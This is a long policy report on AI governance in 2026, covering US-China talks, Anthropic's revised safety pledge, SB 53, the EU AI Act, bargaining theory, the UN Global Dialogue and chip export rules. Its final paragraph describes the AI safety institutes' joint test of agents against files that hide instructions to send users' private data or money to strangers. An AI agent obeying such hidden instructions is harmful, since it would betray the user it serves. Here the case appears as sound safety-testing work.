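Two days after the essays came out, Chinese AI experts rejected the idea of a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, not powerful people with a stake in the result. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development* retells these remarks from the South China Morning Post. (Xinhua's report on the forum left the dispute out and quoted an organiser who called Hong Kong an ideal place to build consensus.)

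The experts' position was close to their government's. In September the Chinese foreign ministry had said it saw no reason for a pause, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Around the same time, Qi (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw the American debate as an attempt to contain China.

Amodei gave them some grounds for this suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he wants Washington to keep its chip export controls while it talks to Beijing about safety. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down under an arrangement meant to keep it behind. American politicians have the opposite worry. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that the United States could not stop AI development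 without losing its edge over China.

There was more agreement in Hong Kong than the headlines suggested. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for compulsory incident reporting and noted that civil aviation keeps innovating under strict safety rules. Amodei's proposed law would also make companies disclose serious incidents. According to the Turkish site DonanımHaber, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun but would rather strengthen monitoring of models than slow their development.

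Xue also warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a serious problem for any limit that depends on a threshold, including the scientists' red lines and OpenAI's proposal. A fixed waiting period works somewhat better because developers would not have to predict which models are dangerous and could use the wait to find out. They would still have to decide which models count as a major advance.

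Slowing down is still at the first stage as an international limit, since both governments have rejected a halt and neither has endorsed a slower pace. A small version has reached the fourth stage inside Anthropic, and the delayed training run may turn out to be an example of the sixth. The proposal did not come from a dialogue, but a dialogue could take up its narrower parts. Officials from the two countries might make more progress on a common list of reportable incidents, or a rule about systems that change their own goals, than on speed.

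### Telling revision from erosion

Some limits ought to change. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for every model trained above a certain threshold of computing power. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with half the computing power, the company should lower the threshold. If new tests show that many models above the threshold are harmless, raising it might be reasonable. An evaluator who treated every change as a broken promise would encourage companies to make promises too vague to need changing.

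Four questions help to separate a legitimate revision from erosion:

| Question | A good answer | Anthropic's revision of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company give notice? | It published the old and new texts before the change applied to any model | It published the new policy openly |
| Did it give reasons that others can check? | It named the evidence that changed its mind | Partly; outsiders can watch rivals, but Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead |
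| Did it put an equally strong safeguard in place of the old one? | The new rule would stop the same dangerous release | No; it promised risk reports and safety roadmaps, which inform people but do not hold a model back |
| Did outsiders review it? | Someone independent could object, and the company had to answer | No outside body had the power to refuse the change |

By this test the revision looks more like erosion, even though the company announced it openly and argued for it. The third question matters most, because a company that removes its only effective safeguard creates the same danger whether it does so in secret or with ample notice and excellent reasons.

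Anthropic has since restored some of what it gave up. It published a redacted risk report in August, has admitted outside evaluators, and has postponed a training run. Admitting the evaluators would be the most important of these changes if they can publish their findings. Amodei says Anthropic postponed the training run to improve security and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. Starting the run in January would be in line with the limit if the company publishes what had to improve and lets the evaluators confirm that it did. If it starts then and says only that it is satisfied, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the postponement was restraint or an ordinary delay.

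Reinterpretation is harder to detect than revision because the text stays the same. "Humans should always be involved" could mean in 2026 that an officer chooses each target and in 2029 that an officer switches the system on in the morning. No one would have announced a change, and both governments could say they had kept their word. The best protection is to record what the participants meant at the start. Negotiators could attach ten short scenarios to a limit, and each side could mark the ones that would violate it. An evaluator could put the same scenarios to officials every year and see whether their answers had changed.

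### How law can fix a voluntary limit

A law can make it harder for a company to withdraw a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

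This comes close to turning the main Seoul promise, to publish a framework, into a legal duty. But the law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and did not prevent it. In terms of the four questions, the law guarantees notice and reasons, but each company still decides how strict its framework is. The penalty is also small for a company that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model.

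The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of a company's own policy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which may well be more than it would lose by delaying a model for a few months.

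A voluntary code of practice shows companies how they can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, much as the Seoul signatories did. They still define the risk levels themselves, but the Commission can ask for their reasoning and challenge it, an outside review that the Seoul promise lacked.

The EU law does not cover military AI, so it does not apply to the understanding reached in Shenzhen, and it reaches American and Chinese companies only if they do business in Europe. Legislatures can also weaken laws, but they usually have to do so in public and after a vote, whereas a company can change its policy quickly. Amodei now wants a US federal law that sets minimum safety standards and lets states set stricter rules in many areas. If Congress passed one that let a regulator stop a training run, neither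 Anthropic nor its competitors could drop the limit on their own, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

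## What unequal bargaining power does to the result

Rules that last for years may still mainly serve whoever had the most power when the parties agreed on them. A dialogue that produced such rules would fail the fair-say standard, which requires that the countries and people affected by advanced AI influence the result and share in the gains. The South Centre, a think tank for developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that talks on governing AI are legitimate only if poorer countries take part substantively and have an equal voice.

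Besides justice, there are practical reasons to give less powerful countries a say. Governments that had no part in making a rule have less reason to enforce it, and some of the enforcement will fall to countries that build no frontier models themselves, because developers can train a dangerous system in a Malaysian data centre just as they can in a Texan one. Poorer countries may also notice faults that developers miss, for instance if a model's safeguards work in English but fail in a language that none of the testers speak. Concentration of power is also one of the three risks that Yoshua Bengio named to the Security Council, and a dialogue that left all decisions to the most powerful could make it worse.

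### Everyone, or a capable few

The opposing case is that a few countries and companies hold most of the capability. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and a handful of companies train the most capable models. If these few agreed on a safeguard, it would cover most of the danger from frontier models, whatever the other 191 UN members thought of it. A small group can also meet at short notice and discuss things that nobody would raise in front of 193 delegations.

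The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how universal membership makes a forum legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. If each government independently had a 98% chance of accepting a demanding text, all seven members of a small group would accept it about 87% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 2% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so the true gap is smaller, but hosts who want every signature still have a strong reason to ask for very little.

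The two groups would also talk about different things. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Giving every government a say may therefore draw a dialogue away from catastrophic risks. But the two priorities overlap. The South Centre wants developing countries to have institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and a country needs such institutions to recognise a dangerous model.

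Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which small coalitions work within a universal forum. Some would pool computing power to depend less on the United States and China. Others would agree on technical standards that more countries could adopt later. Costa Rica suggested starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. Chatham House concedes that none of this could bind Washington or Beijing. Countries outside a coalition would have a fair say only if they could change its rules before adopting them.

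### Outside options

Bargaining power depends more on each party's outside option than on who takes part in the talks. An outside option is what a party can secure for itself if the talks end without an agreement. John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how outside options could determine the terms of a deal.

Suppose two countries can produce benefits worth 10 by cooperating. Without an agreement, the stronger would get 4 and the weaker 1, so agreeing creates a joint gain of 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options:

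(stronger's share − 4) × (weaker's share − 1)

The product is largest when each gains 2.5, so the stronger party gets 6.5 and the weaker gets 3.5. Nash derived this rule from four conditions: the parties waste nothing, equally placed parties get equal shares, the units each party uses to measure its benefits do not matter, and removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the result.

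| Stronger party's outside option | Weaker party's outside option | Joint gain | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 and 2 |
| 9.5 | 1 | −0.5 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 and 3 |

When the stronger party's outside option rises from 4 to 7, the weaker party's share falls from 3.5 to 2, although its own outside option has not changed. If the stronger party's outside option reaches 9.5, no division of the 10 points leaves both better off, and the talks fail even if both negotiate in good faith. The last two rows show that the weaker party gains half a point for each point it adds to its outside option and loses half a point for each point others take away from that option.

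The model assumes that each side knows the other's outside option and that both will keep the agreement, and it leaves out anyone outside the negotiation. For AI, the hardest quantity to estimate is the danger of having no agreement. A country that expects to win a race might put its outside option at 9.5. If it then learned that the race carried an expected loss of 3 from accidents, its outside option would fall to 6.5, and the two countries could settle at 7.75 and 2.25 (assuming the weaker country's outside option stays at 1). Scientists who meet unofficially could affect a bargain between governments by changing such estimates.

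### Hard bargaining, exclusion and formal equality

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a long future makes promises easier to enforce. But James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that it also gives both sides more reason to hold out for a better deal, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

Take the weaker country in the first row of the table, and suppose that it gets its share every year. It can accept 3.5 a year now, or refuse for a year, live on its outside option of 1, and then get 4.5 a year. With w again as the weight on next year's payoff, holding out is better when

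1 + 4.5w ÷ (1 − w) > 3.5 ÷ (1 − w)

which is true when w is above about 0.71. At a weight of 0.63, the country should accept at once. At 0.9 it should hold out, since accepting is worth 35 in total and waiting is worth 41.5. (This assumes that waiting is sure to work. If both sides wait, neither gets anything extra.)

Delay can therefore mean that both governments take an agreement seriously and expect it to last, or that neither wants one. Negotiators could lower the stakes by agreeing to a one-year trial of, for example, a definition of "serious incident", though a promise that expires soon is harder to enforce.

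Lloyd Gruber described another kind of power in *Ruling the World* (2000). Some states can go ahead without the others, and doing so removes the status quo the others would have preferred. Mexico is one of his main examples. After the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, Mexico could no longer choose a North America without one. It could join or be left out, so joining was rational even if it would have preferred no agreement at all.

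Suppose a country has a payoff of 3 under present conditions. A group of powerful states then adopts its own AI rules, which cut the country's payoff to 1 if it stays out and 2 if it joins. The country will join, and an evaluator who compares 2 with 1 will report that it gained from the agreement, even though it is worse off than before the rules were adopted. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that everyone benefited.

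Equal formal rights do not prevent stronger parties from shaping the result. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), Richard Steinberg examined world trade talks, where governments decide by consensus and any member can in principle block a decision. He found that the talks often opened under rules that treated members as equals, but that the United States and the European Community used their market power to conclude them. At the end of the Uruguay Round in the 1990s, the two left the old trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries kept their right to block, but they had to accept the whole package, including intellectual property rules that many of them disliked, or lose their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

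According to Steinberg, consensus was also useful to powerful members because it gave them information about what other members would accept and made the outcome look more legitimate. An equal seat therefore helps weaker members, but an evaluator has to look at the result to find out how much.

### The United States and China

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that talks with China on AI were possible because the United States was in the lead. In Nash's model, a larger American lead improves the American outside option, which shrinks the joint gain and makes an agreement less likely. It may also worsen China's outside option, which enlarges the joint gain. The model supports Bessent's claim only if the second effect is larger. He could also be right for a reason the model leaves out, if American hawks tolerate talks with a rival that is behind but would block talks with an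 equal.

The United States can also weaken China's outside option directly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

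If the chip rule works, it moves China towards the last row of the table, where the weaker party gets 3 instead of 3.5. A deal on AI safety could therefore reflect the rule without mentioning chips.

There is some evidence that Washington meant the rule as leverage. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that officials wrote the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, which is run by Bessent, who leads the AI talks.

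But there is also a domestic explanation, since the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions about a Singapore-based company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Chip controls were also not on the agenda for the September AI talks. A control that Washington refuses to trade still weakens China's outside option, but China cannot get it lifted by making a concession.

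China has leverage of its own, mainly through minerals that American manufacturers need. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before China restricted them. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of November, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule, as NDTV reported. China nevertheless extended the suspension. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

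Beijing may have had reasons other than pressure to be more accommodating, though a supporter of the rule could credit the pressure. Xi had called for cooperation on AI before, and he may have wanted to protect the trade truce or save the minerals for a later dispute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. Neither side is known to have changed its position on AI safety that week.

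The terms of the planned incident channel would be better evidence. Beijing does not want Washington alone to decide which incidents are serious. If the final text lets Washington decide, and China gets nothing in return, unequal power probably shaped the result. If the two sides agree on a definition of a serious incident, the American lead mattered less than Bessent thinks, at least on this subject.

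Leverage can also weaken over time. Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and if these become good enough, China's outside option will improve. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. By then, Beijing may not be willing to give up much for them. The controls also make American safety proposals look self-serving, as the Chinese reaction to the idea of slowing AI development has shown.

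### AI powers and everyone else

All 193 UN members had a right to attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came, about 84% of the membership. The exact number is unclear, however. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives nearly 170 states, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives more than 100 countries.

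The United States took part only at working level, with a speech by a White House adviser, as Tanner and colleagues report. China sent its ambassador in Geneva, who called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, said in a joint statement with China that the dialogue should be judged by whether more developing countries gain access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", and not by the number of meetings or statements.

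The fairest way to judge the dialogue from their point of view is to compare what they asked for with what they got:

| Request from developing countries | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than access: the capacity to develop and govern AI | The co-chairs' summary lists this as an area of agreement |
| A Global Fund on AI | Still a proposal in July; no prominent report of pledges since |
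| Money for delegates' travel | Left to voluntary contributions |
| No overlapping sessions, because many delegations are small | The co-chairs' draft programme avoided them |
| Compulsory sharing of technology | The summary supports access but creates no duty |

The first row matches the position of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, but the bloc may not have caused the result. It had warned that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape technology, and the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, agreed that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", according to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's scientific panel had made the same point in its report days earlier, so the co-chairs may have got it from the scientists. The summary also treats human rights as an area of agreement. The European Union,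 Australia and Uruguay had all stressed human rights, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the Group of 77's statement, so this wording did not come from the bloc.

Money is a harder test than wording. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries (Philippine Daily Tribune, 2026). Split equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, that would be about $22 million each. In April, the Group of 77 pointed out that the fund was missing from the proposed programme for Geneva. On the first day of the meeting, the president of the General Assembly said the fund would not be set up before September (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

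Some money has arrived by another route, a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa that the United Arab Emirates launched in November 2025. A year later, an official said slightly more than 10% of it was in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office involved finances Emirati exporters, partly by lending to governments that buy from them. African countries may well benefit, but the lender has much more say over suppliers than it would have in a UN fund. The South Centre had warned against this kind of dependence on a single supplier's technology.

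Bargaining also shaped the rules of the dialogue itself. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an earlier draft mentioned a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will instead work towards "common understandings". The same negotiations left the UN to support the dialogue from existing resources.

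Yet the United States could not stop the General Assembly from appointing the scientific panel. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The majority went ahead without the leading AI country, but it did not quite have the power that Gruber described. The vote did not put Washington at a disadvantage for staying out, and it did not give the panel access to anything inside American companies.

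Civil society groups had even less power than small states. In a joint report, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises, they asked for help with visas, earlier confirmation of speakers, and red lines in the co-chairs' summary, such as one against AI that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. The UN's abstract lists four areas of agreement, none of which is a red line.

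The chip rule shows how two powers can impose burdens on others without consulting them. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for the most advanced chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month, so an American firm can run a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the Emirates need licences too, with an exception for approved companies. Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them.

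This kind of pressure may still produce something a safety dialogue would want. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Governments could use such records to find out who is training large models. If Malaysia did this because of American pressure, unequal power led to more transparency than any AI summit has achieved on the subject. The result would still fail the fair-say standard if Malaysia had no influence over what happens to the data.

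Weaker states can improve their position by pooling computing power, as Chatham House suggests, or by playing the two powers off against each other. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. A country that can run a free Chinese model on its own computers has a better outside option when it deals with Washington. In the table, moving from the first row to the fourth raises its share from 3.5 to 4.

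The United States and China are competing for partners. By July, Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting. A small state can use this competition to get better terms, but only while it can credibly threaten to switch sides. Many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, which suggests that joining had not given them much bargaining power.

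### Companies and governments

Governments have much more legal power than companies, including the power to ban a product. But companies have the models, the engineers who understand them and most of the evidence about their dangers. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion complained that outsiders could see little of how developers reduce risks beyond what the companies choose to publish.

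Unequal information affects bargaining even if everyone is honest about their aims. Suppose a government wants 60 days of outside testing before a release, and the testing would be worth $300 million to the public. The company says the delay would cost it $500 million, but the true figure is $100 million. If the government can't check, it will drop the demand, and the public will lose a net $200 million. An auditor with access to the company's plans could change the result without any new legal power.

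Companies also take part in dialogues where most countries have no seat. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UN's telecommunications agency has since launched a commission whose roughly 44 members include heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Togo may gain more from direct contact with Nvidia than from speaking at a meeting in Geneva. An evaluator should find out who drafts the commission's proposals before deciding whose influence has grown.

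On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is a domestic agreement rather than a multilateral dialogue, but it covers many of the companies whose models other countries worry about, and those countries had no part in it.

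The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect given each side's alternatives to a deal. If talks fail, a government can usually pass a law instead. But Trump has long opposed regulation, so the companies had little reason to fear a law and could refuse anything more demanding than a weak promise. Similarly, an executive order from June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, and states that they need no licence.

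The companies' defenders could reply that auditors will learn things no regulator knows today, and that a law would have taken years. This is reasonable if the auditors are independent. Outsiders should ask who chooses them, who reads their reports, and whether a bad report can delay a model.

Washington has power over these companies and is willing to use it when it wants something from them. A presidential memorandum from June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government also held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which made members of Pax Silica nervous about their access. The accord's weakness probably has more to do with what the government wanted than with how much power it had.

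A change in outside options will soon provide a test of how bargaining power affects the result. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal law somewhat more likely, although Trump can veto one. If the companies accept stricter terms in 2027, such as publishing their auditors' findings, and the wording follows a bill they fear, the threat of a law will have strengthened the government's bargaining position. Another frightening incident could also lead the companies to accept stricter terms, so an evaluator would need records of what they feared to identify the cause.

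### Measuring influence

Attendance shows who was allowed in. Five other questions come closer to showing who had influence:

| Question | What to check | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | Requests made before the meeting, compared with the final programme | The Global Fund on AI was missing from the programme proposed for Geneva |
| Whose wording survived? | Successive drafts, with the source of each change | The co-chairs adopted "capacity, not access alone" |
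| Who can block? | Lost votes, dropped phrases, and whether a decision had any effect without the objector | The United States lost the vote on the scientific panel |
| Who bears the costs? | Licences, delays and spending, including those of countries outside the talks | Five countries need new licences because of a dispute between two others |
| Who gets access and funds? | Money paid and computing power delivered, with the conditions attached | The Emirates have begun to spend on AI in Africa, through their export office |

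Wording is the easiest of these to count and to misread. Suppose poorer states make 20 proposals before a summit and 12 of them, or 60%, appear in the final text. If the major powers already supported 9 of those 12 and none of the other 8, the 9 would have survived anyway. Only 3 of the 11 proposals without that support survived, or 27%, which is a much better measure of influence. An evaluator should also check whether those 3 kept their force, because "shall provide" can turn into "may consider" between drafts.

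Access to the drafts is also unequal. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's meeting after the Geneva dialogue asked for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions. Until the organisers publish this information, outsiders can only compare the submissions with the outcome.

The five measures can also give conflicting results. A country might get none of its wording into a text and still receive a data centre, or write half of the text and receive nothing. Averaging the measures would therefore be a mistake. The Group of 77 has said it cares most about the last measure, so a good result on wording alone should not count as success by the bloc's own standard.

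### Did inequality help or hinder?

States can reach agreement despite unequal power. A leading state may be able to move first, take on burdens that others can't, or share its testing methods for free. If inequality helped in a particular case, there should be evidence that the leader took a step it would not have taken among equals, and that weaker participants ended up better off than before the talks. The second condition matters because countries that join only to avoid exclusion, as in Gruber's argument, will also sign and may even praise the result.

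If inequality hindered agreement, the stronger side will have rejected terms that it accepted when its lead was smaller, or the weaker side will have refused a safeguard that seemed designed to keep it behind. The second is easier to prove because governments that feel cheated usually complain in public, while a government that walks away because it expects to win has good reason to give a more flattering explanation.

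The best comparisons are between the same parties' talks on the same subject before and after a change in their outside options. For the United States and China, that change could come from a Chinese chip that performs as well as Nvidia's. If Washington then becomes more willing to discuss limits, its earlier lead was probably an obstacle. If Beijing loses interest in the talks, Bessent was closer to the truth.

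For poorer countries, the New York session in May 2027 offers a similar comparison with Geneva. If several of them have pooled their computing power by then, and the organisers put the Global Fund on the agenda after leaving it out of their proposal for Geneva, that would suggest that better outside options had increased these countries' influence. The evidence would be stronger if the fund has money and its recipients help decide how to spend it. If 190 delegations attend but the only money on offer still requires recipients to use a particular supplier, the balance of power will have changed little despite the higher attendance.

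## A procedure for judging a dialogue, applied to the network of AI safety institutes

An evaluator who chooses a standard after a dialogue has met can make almost any dialogue look like a success or a failure. The six steps below are meant to prevent this. Each draws on established evaluation methods, but the combination was devised for this report, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before the dialogue meets, record its purpose and the causal chain through which it should reduce risk, naming who has to act at each link.
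2. Estimate the no-dialogue baseline and set dates for review.
3. Choose at least one indicator each for channels, promises, conduct, fairness and harm.
4. List rival explanations for any improvement, such as new laws, incidents or pressure from customers.
5. Look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.
6. Review the verdict after a break, or after a costly test, meaning an event in which a participant can cooperate only by giving up something it wants.

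The evaluator should publish the causal chain, baseline, indicators and rival explanations before the meeting. If the dialogue has already met, documents from before the first meeting are the best substitute.

### Contribution analysis

Most dialogues are one of several causes of an outcome. Around 2000 John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for programmes that have no comparison group. The evaluator asks only whether a programme made a difference alongside other causes. A claim of contribution is credible if the causal chain is plausible, the organisers did what they planned, the expected links in the chain took place, and the evaluator has examined the other influences. The evaluator then writes down the case for a contribution, finds its weakest part and looks for more evidence there.

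One example is the claim that the Seoul summit helped bring about the safety framework of Naver, the South Korean company. In the claimed sequence, Naver signs, a manager is assigned to write a framework, the company's leaders approve it, and Naver publishes it. The published document is evidence only of the last step. If staff had begun drafting before the summit, Seoul may have brought publication forward by a few months but didn't cause it. An evaluator would therefore learn more from the date of the first draft than from rereading the final text.

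### Process tracing

Process tracing tests single claims in a story like this one by looking for evidence within the case. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera described several kinds of test, two of which are particularly useful for dialogues. Failing a hoop test rules out a claim, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms a claim, but failing does little to refute it.

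If the network of AI safety institutes persuaded companies to let governments test their models, the companies must have agreed after the network began its work. The claim fails this hoop test. The network's members first met in November 2024, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank paper written before that meeting, quotes the head of the US institute as saying that all the leading developers had already committed to work with the institute on tests. The network could still have widened access later.

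One example of a smoking gun supports the claim that the network's second joint test changed how its members ran the third. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the third test, lists changes that the organisers made because of the second. For instance, they used two AI models as judges instead of one and asked human reviewers for more detailed notes. The organisers would be unlikely to give this reason if it were false.

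Invented probabilities show how differently the two tests work. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a claim has a 50% chance of being true:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Officials seldom write down why they changed their minds, so the lack of a memo should only slightly lower the estimated probability that the dialogue caused the change. If the change came before the dialogue, that probability should fall almost to zero.

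### Criteria published before the Paris summit

About three weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues. The paper proposed three criteria for success: securing the future of the summit series, bringing in senior figures from the United States and China, and showing progress on earlier promises.

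| Criterion | What they hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A future for the series | A regular schedule, a focus on advanced AI and an open way of choosing hosts | India held the next summit a year later, but with a broader agenda, and the series still has no formal framework |
| Engagement by the United States and China | Senior delegations and renewed commitments | A vice president and a vice premier came; China signed the declaration and the United States refused |
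| Progress on promises | News of company frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes, ideally with new targets | Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had frameworks by March, one of them a draft; the scientific report came out in January; the network published a joint test |

The joint test appeared on 10 February, the day the summit opened, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Of the published criteria, the Paris summit therefore did fairly well on past promises and only half succeeded on the other two.

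Because the criteria were public, the hosts couldn't present high attendance as proof of success. But Dennis and colleagues did not say what would count as failure. JD Vance counted as a senior American, but he used his visit to warn against excessive regulation. A stricter criterion, such as "both governments sign a text that addresses severe risks", would have left less room for argument, but it would have conflicted with Dennis and colleagues' advice that demanding too much during a change of US president could drive participants away.

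Their choice of criteria was not neutral either. The centre had co-hosted a conference on the Seoul commitments with the British institute in November 2024, and Dennis and colleagues described the summit series' survival as perhaps the most crucial goal for Paris. Someone who judges the summits by how much they reduce risk would treat survival as a means and want to know what the later summits did.

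### What the network was for

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS, the network's founding statement aimed to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" and to make the institutes' work complementary and compatible. It set no specific goals, and listed only what cooperation "may include", such as shared research and jointly developed tests. CSIS urged the members to agree on priorities, deliverables and timelines.

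An evaluator therefore has to reconstruct the causal chain. The institutes control only the first two steps, which are agreeing on how to test AI models and making their results comparable. Companies and governments must then trust the results enough to act on them, and those actions must reduce the number of dangerous models that reach the public.

The baseline includes the work that several members were already doing together in pairs. The United States and the United Kingdom had signed an agreement between their institutes in April 2024, the United States had begun a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on joint evaluation tools, and the United Kingdom had partnerships with Canada and France. Without the network, the richer members would probably still have run some joint tests. CSIS's list shows no such agreement for Kenya, so the network may have made the most difference there.

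### Joint tests and published methods

The members have published three joint tests, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which tested how well safeguards work in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The third tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks.

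Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Some were direct requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed these if it did the task and ignored the hidden instruction, and failed if it obeyed the instruction even partly or refused the task. The agents' tools only simulated their effects, which made the test less realistic but kept it from harming anyone.

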